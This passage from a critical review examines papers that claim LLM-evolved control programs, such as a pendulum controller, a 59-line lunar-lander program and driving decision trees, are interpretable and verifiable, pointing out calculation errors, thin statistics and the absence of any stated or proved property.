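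Part of the problem is probably a sign error. The Python code computes the angle as arctan2(−s, c), and the minus sign suggests that the program measures the angle in the opposite direction from the speed. If so, the push is −5θ − 0.9θ′, which points the right way. But gravity pulls with 19.62θ, so a push of 5θ is still too weak unless one unit of action accelerates the pendulum by more than 19.62/5 = 3.92 radians per second squared. Bosio and Mueller describe the motor's limit as one sixth of the torque needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal, which corresponds to 19.62/6 = 3.27 and is not enough.

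They report that their programs perform the task successfully, so the simulated motor is probably stronger than described. The analysis is easy, but its result depends on a number that the paper gives incorrectly, an error that anyone trying to complete the proof would have noticed.

Bosio and Mueller's evidence for explainability is better. In a second task, a cup has to catch a ball that hangs from it on a string. The best program for this task has ten conditions and is harder to follow. They worked through it and removed conditions that can never be true because the cup can't move that far. They also saw in simulation that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added a two-line rule that lowers the cup's target slightly when the ball is well above it. In 10,000 simulated attempts with each version, the corrected program failed to catch the ball much less often.

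People corrected a controller with the help of its code, but they had designed the method themselves and found the fault by watching a video. The code helped them fix it, since nobody can add such a rule to a network by typing two lines.

Bosio and Mueller's simplified version of the program also contains an error. The original code raises the cup if the ball's height is below −0.2, but the simplified formula uses 0.2, apparently because a minus sign was lost. If the ball is at height 0 and barely moving while the cup moves sideways at 0.3, the code lowers the cup and the formula raises it. An SMT solver comparing the two versions would find such a case immediately. The error did not affect the experiment, because the new rule was added to the original code, but it shows that careful readers can make mistakes even with a program they know well. Bosio and Mueller write that user studies "could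 help" to establish how well the method serves its users.

### A lunar lander in 59 lines

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to improve programs that land a simulated spacecraft. They write that engineers can inspect, modify and formally verify the resulting programs, but they state no property to be verified and report no proof. They name line count and cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) as measures of interpretability, but report only line count, which is 59 for the best program.

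They report that this program succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The only test size they give is ten landings per program. If both rates rest on ten landings, the program succeeded seven times and the network six. If each controller had a 65% chance of success on every landing, the program would still succeed more often than the network in about 41% of such comparisons. The 70% is also the result for the best program from an extended search. In the standard search, the same method averaged 40% over five runs.

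"Success" here means a score of at least 200, so a safe landing can still count as a failure. The program averaged 143.6. If 70% of its landings scored 200 or more, the other 30% must have averaged 12 or less, which suggests crashes or near-crashes. The network averaged 214, with a spread of 27. If that is the spread between landings, the network probably never crashed, because even one crash in ten landings would have made the spread much larger. Its failures may have been safe landings that scored slightly below 200. Guo and colleagues say their program is more reliable in "safety-critical metrics", but on this reading the network was safer.

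A proof about the program would not have been difficult. Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt that distinguishes three ranges of height. In each range, the first test concerns the speed of descent. The program fires the main engine if the lander is above a height of 0.6 and falling faster than 1.0, between 0.6 and 0.2 and falling faster than 0.5, or lower still and falling faster than 0.2, all in the simulator's units. It follows that

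□(descent speed > 1.0 → main engine on).

A lander falling that fast exceeds the limit in all three ranges, so the proof consists of three short cases.

This property has an unpleasant consequence. Kohler and colleagues suggest checking instead whether a lunar lander's controller can ever push the craft towards the ground when it is already low. The program in the excerpt can. When the lander is at a height of 0.5, falling at 0.6 and tilted by 115 degrees, its main engine points partly upwards. The program tests the speed before the tilt, so it fires the main engine and drives the lander down.

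The full program has extra rules for rotation and leg contact, which may prevent this, and a motion model would be needed to show whether the lander can get into such a position. The excerpt at least supports the claim that short programs are easy to analyse, since a reader can find both the proof and the counterexample by hand. It does not support the further claim by Guo and colleagues that neural networks are too opaque to verify formally. Kohler and colleagues verified properties of many small networks, although the network that Guo and colleagues trained is larger.

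### Driving rules with 34 levels

In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompt the language model o3-mini in three roles to write a program for motorway driving. It describes driving tactics in words, turns them into a decision tree in Python, and examines each collision to suggest corrections. They call the resulting decisions "highly interpretable" and write that human experts can easily read a tree and find weaknesses in its logic.

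They did not test this with experts. In their experiments, the language model o3-mini finds the faults, so they have shown at most that o3-mini can use the code to improve the driving. They also state no property to verify and report no proof.

The driving results come from 20 simulated scenarios in each of three settings. A run ends at a preset time limit or when something hazardous happens, such as a collision. The published figures are average driving times in seconds:

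| Setting | PPO | DiLu | ADRD | ADRD runs that can have reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, normal traffic | 10.90 | 23.00 | 25.15 | unknown |
| 5 lanes, dense traffic | 8.60 | 16.00 | 16.75 | at most 13 of 20 |
| 6 lanes, very dense traffic | 5.50 | 10.10 | 13.55 | at most 10 of 20 |

Zeng and colleagues do not give the time limit, so the average of 25.15 seconds is hard to interpret. Nearly every run in normal traffic could have gone without trouble if the limit was 26 seconds, but most of them failed if it was 60.

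The time limit must be at least 25.15 seconds, because no average can exceed it. The last column is calculated from this minimum and assumes that all three settings had the same limit. On that assumption, at least half of the runs in the hardest setting ended in a hazardous event. The car drives at 20 to 40 metres per second, so it travelled between 270 and 540 metres on average. The system lasted longer than the two alternatives in every setting, but its lead over DiLu in dense traffic was less than a second. With 20 runs and no measure of spread, that lead could easily be due to chance.

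The trees vary a lot. In separate tests with lighter traffic than in the table, Zeng and colleagues asked for an aggressive driving style and increased the traffic density in three steps. The tree grew from 49 to 61 and then 65 nodes, while its depth went from 10 to 12 and then 34 levels. The last tree is practically a single chain of conditions. To explain an action at the bottom, a reader has to check that more than thirty earlier conditions do not apply. People may be able to do this, especially if the conditions are well named, but somebody would have to test it.

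A proof that the car never crashes would also have to assume that slower vehicles never block every lane ahead. The simulator has no command for hard braking and does not let the car drive slower than 20 metres per second, so no program can avoid a collision in such traffic. The program receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator, so the proof would need a further assumption about perception to apply to a real car.

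### Twenty students who understood the code

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents MLES, a system that shows a language model pictures of how a program behaves so that the model can identify what went wrong and improve the program. To check whether people can read the resulting programs, the researchers gave them to 20 graduate students with a background in computer science. The students reported that they could understand the code and found its detailed comments particularly helpful.

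This is more than the other teams did, but the main text mentions no comparison group and no task in which the students had to predict an action, find a fault or make a correction. The formal-methods experts in the capture-the-flag experiment were also confident, even when they were wrong.

The remark about comments calls for some caution, because the language model writes the comments as well as the code, and a clear comment can be wrong. According to the comment in Bosio and Mueller's pendulum program, for example, the action is between −1 and 1, but the code does not guarantee this. Students who relied on the comments may have understood what the program was meant to do rather than what it does. Researchers could test this by changing a line of code, leaving its comment unchanged, and counting how many readers notice.

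Hu and colleagues also present the programs as verifiable. A proof would be valuable because it would cover every starting situation in the model, and their results show that success in a few situations may not carry over to others. In their version of the lunar-lander task, a score above 1 means that every landing succeeded. MLES averaged 1.090 on the five starting situations it trained on but only 0.819 on ten others, so some of those landings must have failed. PPO also did worse on the new situations, falling from 1.032 to 0.846.

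It is not obvious what anyone could prove about the program for their other task, a racing game. The program receives an image of 96 × 96 colour pixels, or 27,648 numbers. A person may be able to follow every line that processes these numbers, but "the car stays on the track" is not a statement about pixels, so the specification problem for perception remains even when the program is readable.

### What readable code does support

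Researchers who make these claims can fairly reply that readable code is a first step, because an engineer can inspect the program now and someone else can prove a property of it later. The examples above support this. Bosio and Mueller repaired their ball-catching program with two lines, and the lander excerpt yields a proof and a counterexample in a few minutes.

That reply supports the word "verifiable" only in its weakest sense, that a proof can be attempted, and gives no reason to expect the attempt to succeed. Guo and colleagues go further, writing that people can review, audit and certify a 59-line function in ways impossible for a large network. A certifier would need to know what the function guarantees, and so far nobody has stated a guarantee. The same wording appears outside vehicles and robots. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) describes factory-scheduling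 programs that users can "verify and edit", although a single condition in its example adds up five weighted measures of the factory's state.

Teams that carried out proofs have published much more for readers to check. The VIPER team published the property it checked, its motion model and the case in which its first Pong tree lost. The team that audited the steel-rolling controllers published its specifications and its own tool's errors. Readers can use these details to see exactly what the guarantees cover, which in both projects is less than the word "verified" suggests.

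A company that calls its driving software verifiable has to say what property it has proved, under what assumptions, and how. It may have a proof that it keeps private because source code and detailed safety documents are valuable to competitors, so the lack of a public proof doesn't mean that none exists. But outsiders can't rely on evidence they have no way to check, and a general endorsement, such as the conclusion of the Aurora audit, doesn't supply that evidence. A company could let an independent auditor rerun its proofs in confidence and publish only the properties, the assumptions and the auditor's result. This would show the public what the company means by "verifiable" while revealing little about its code to competitors.
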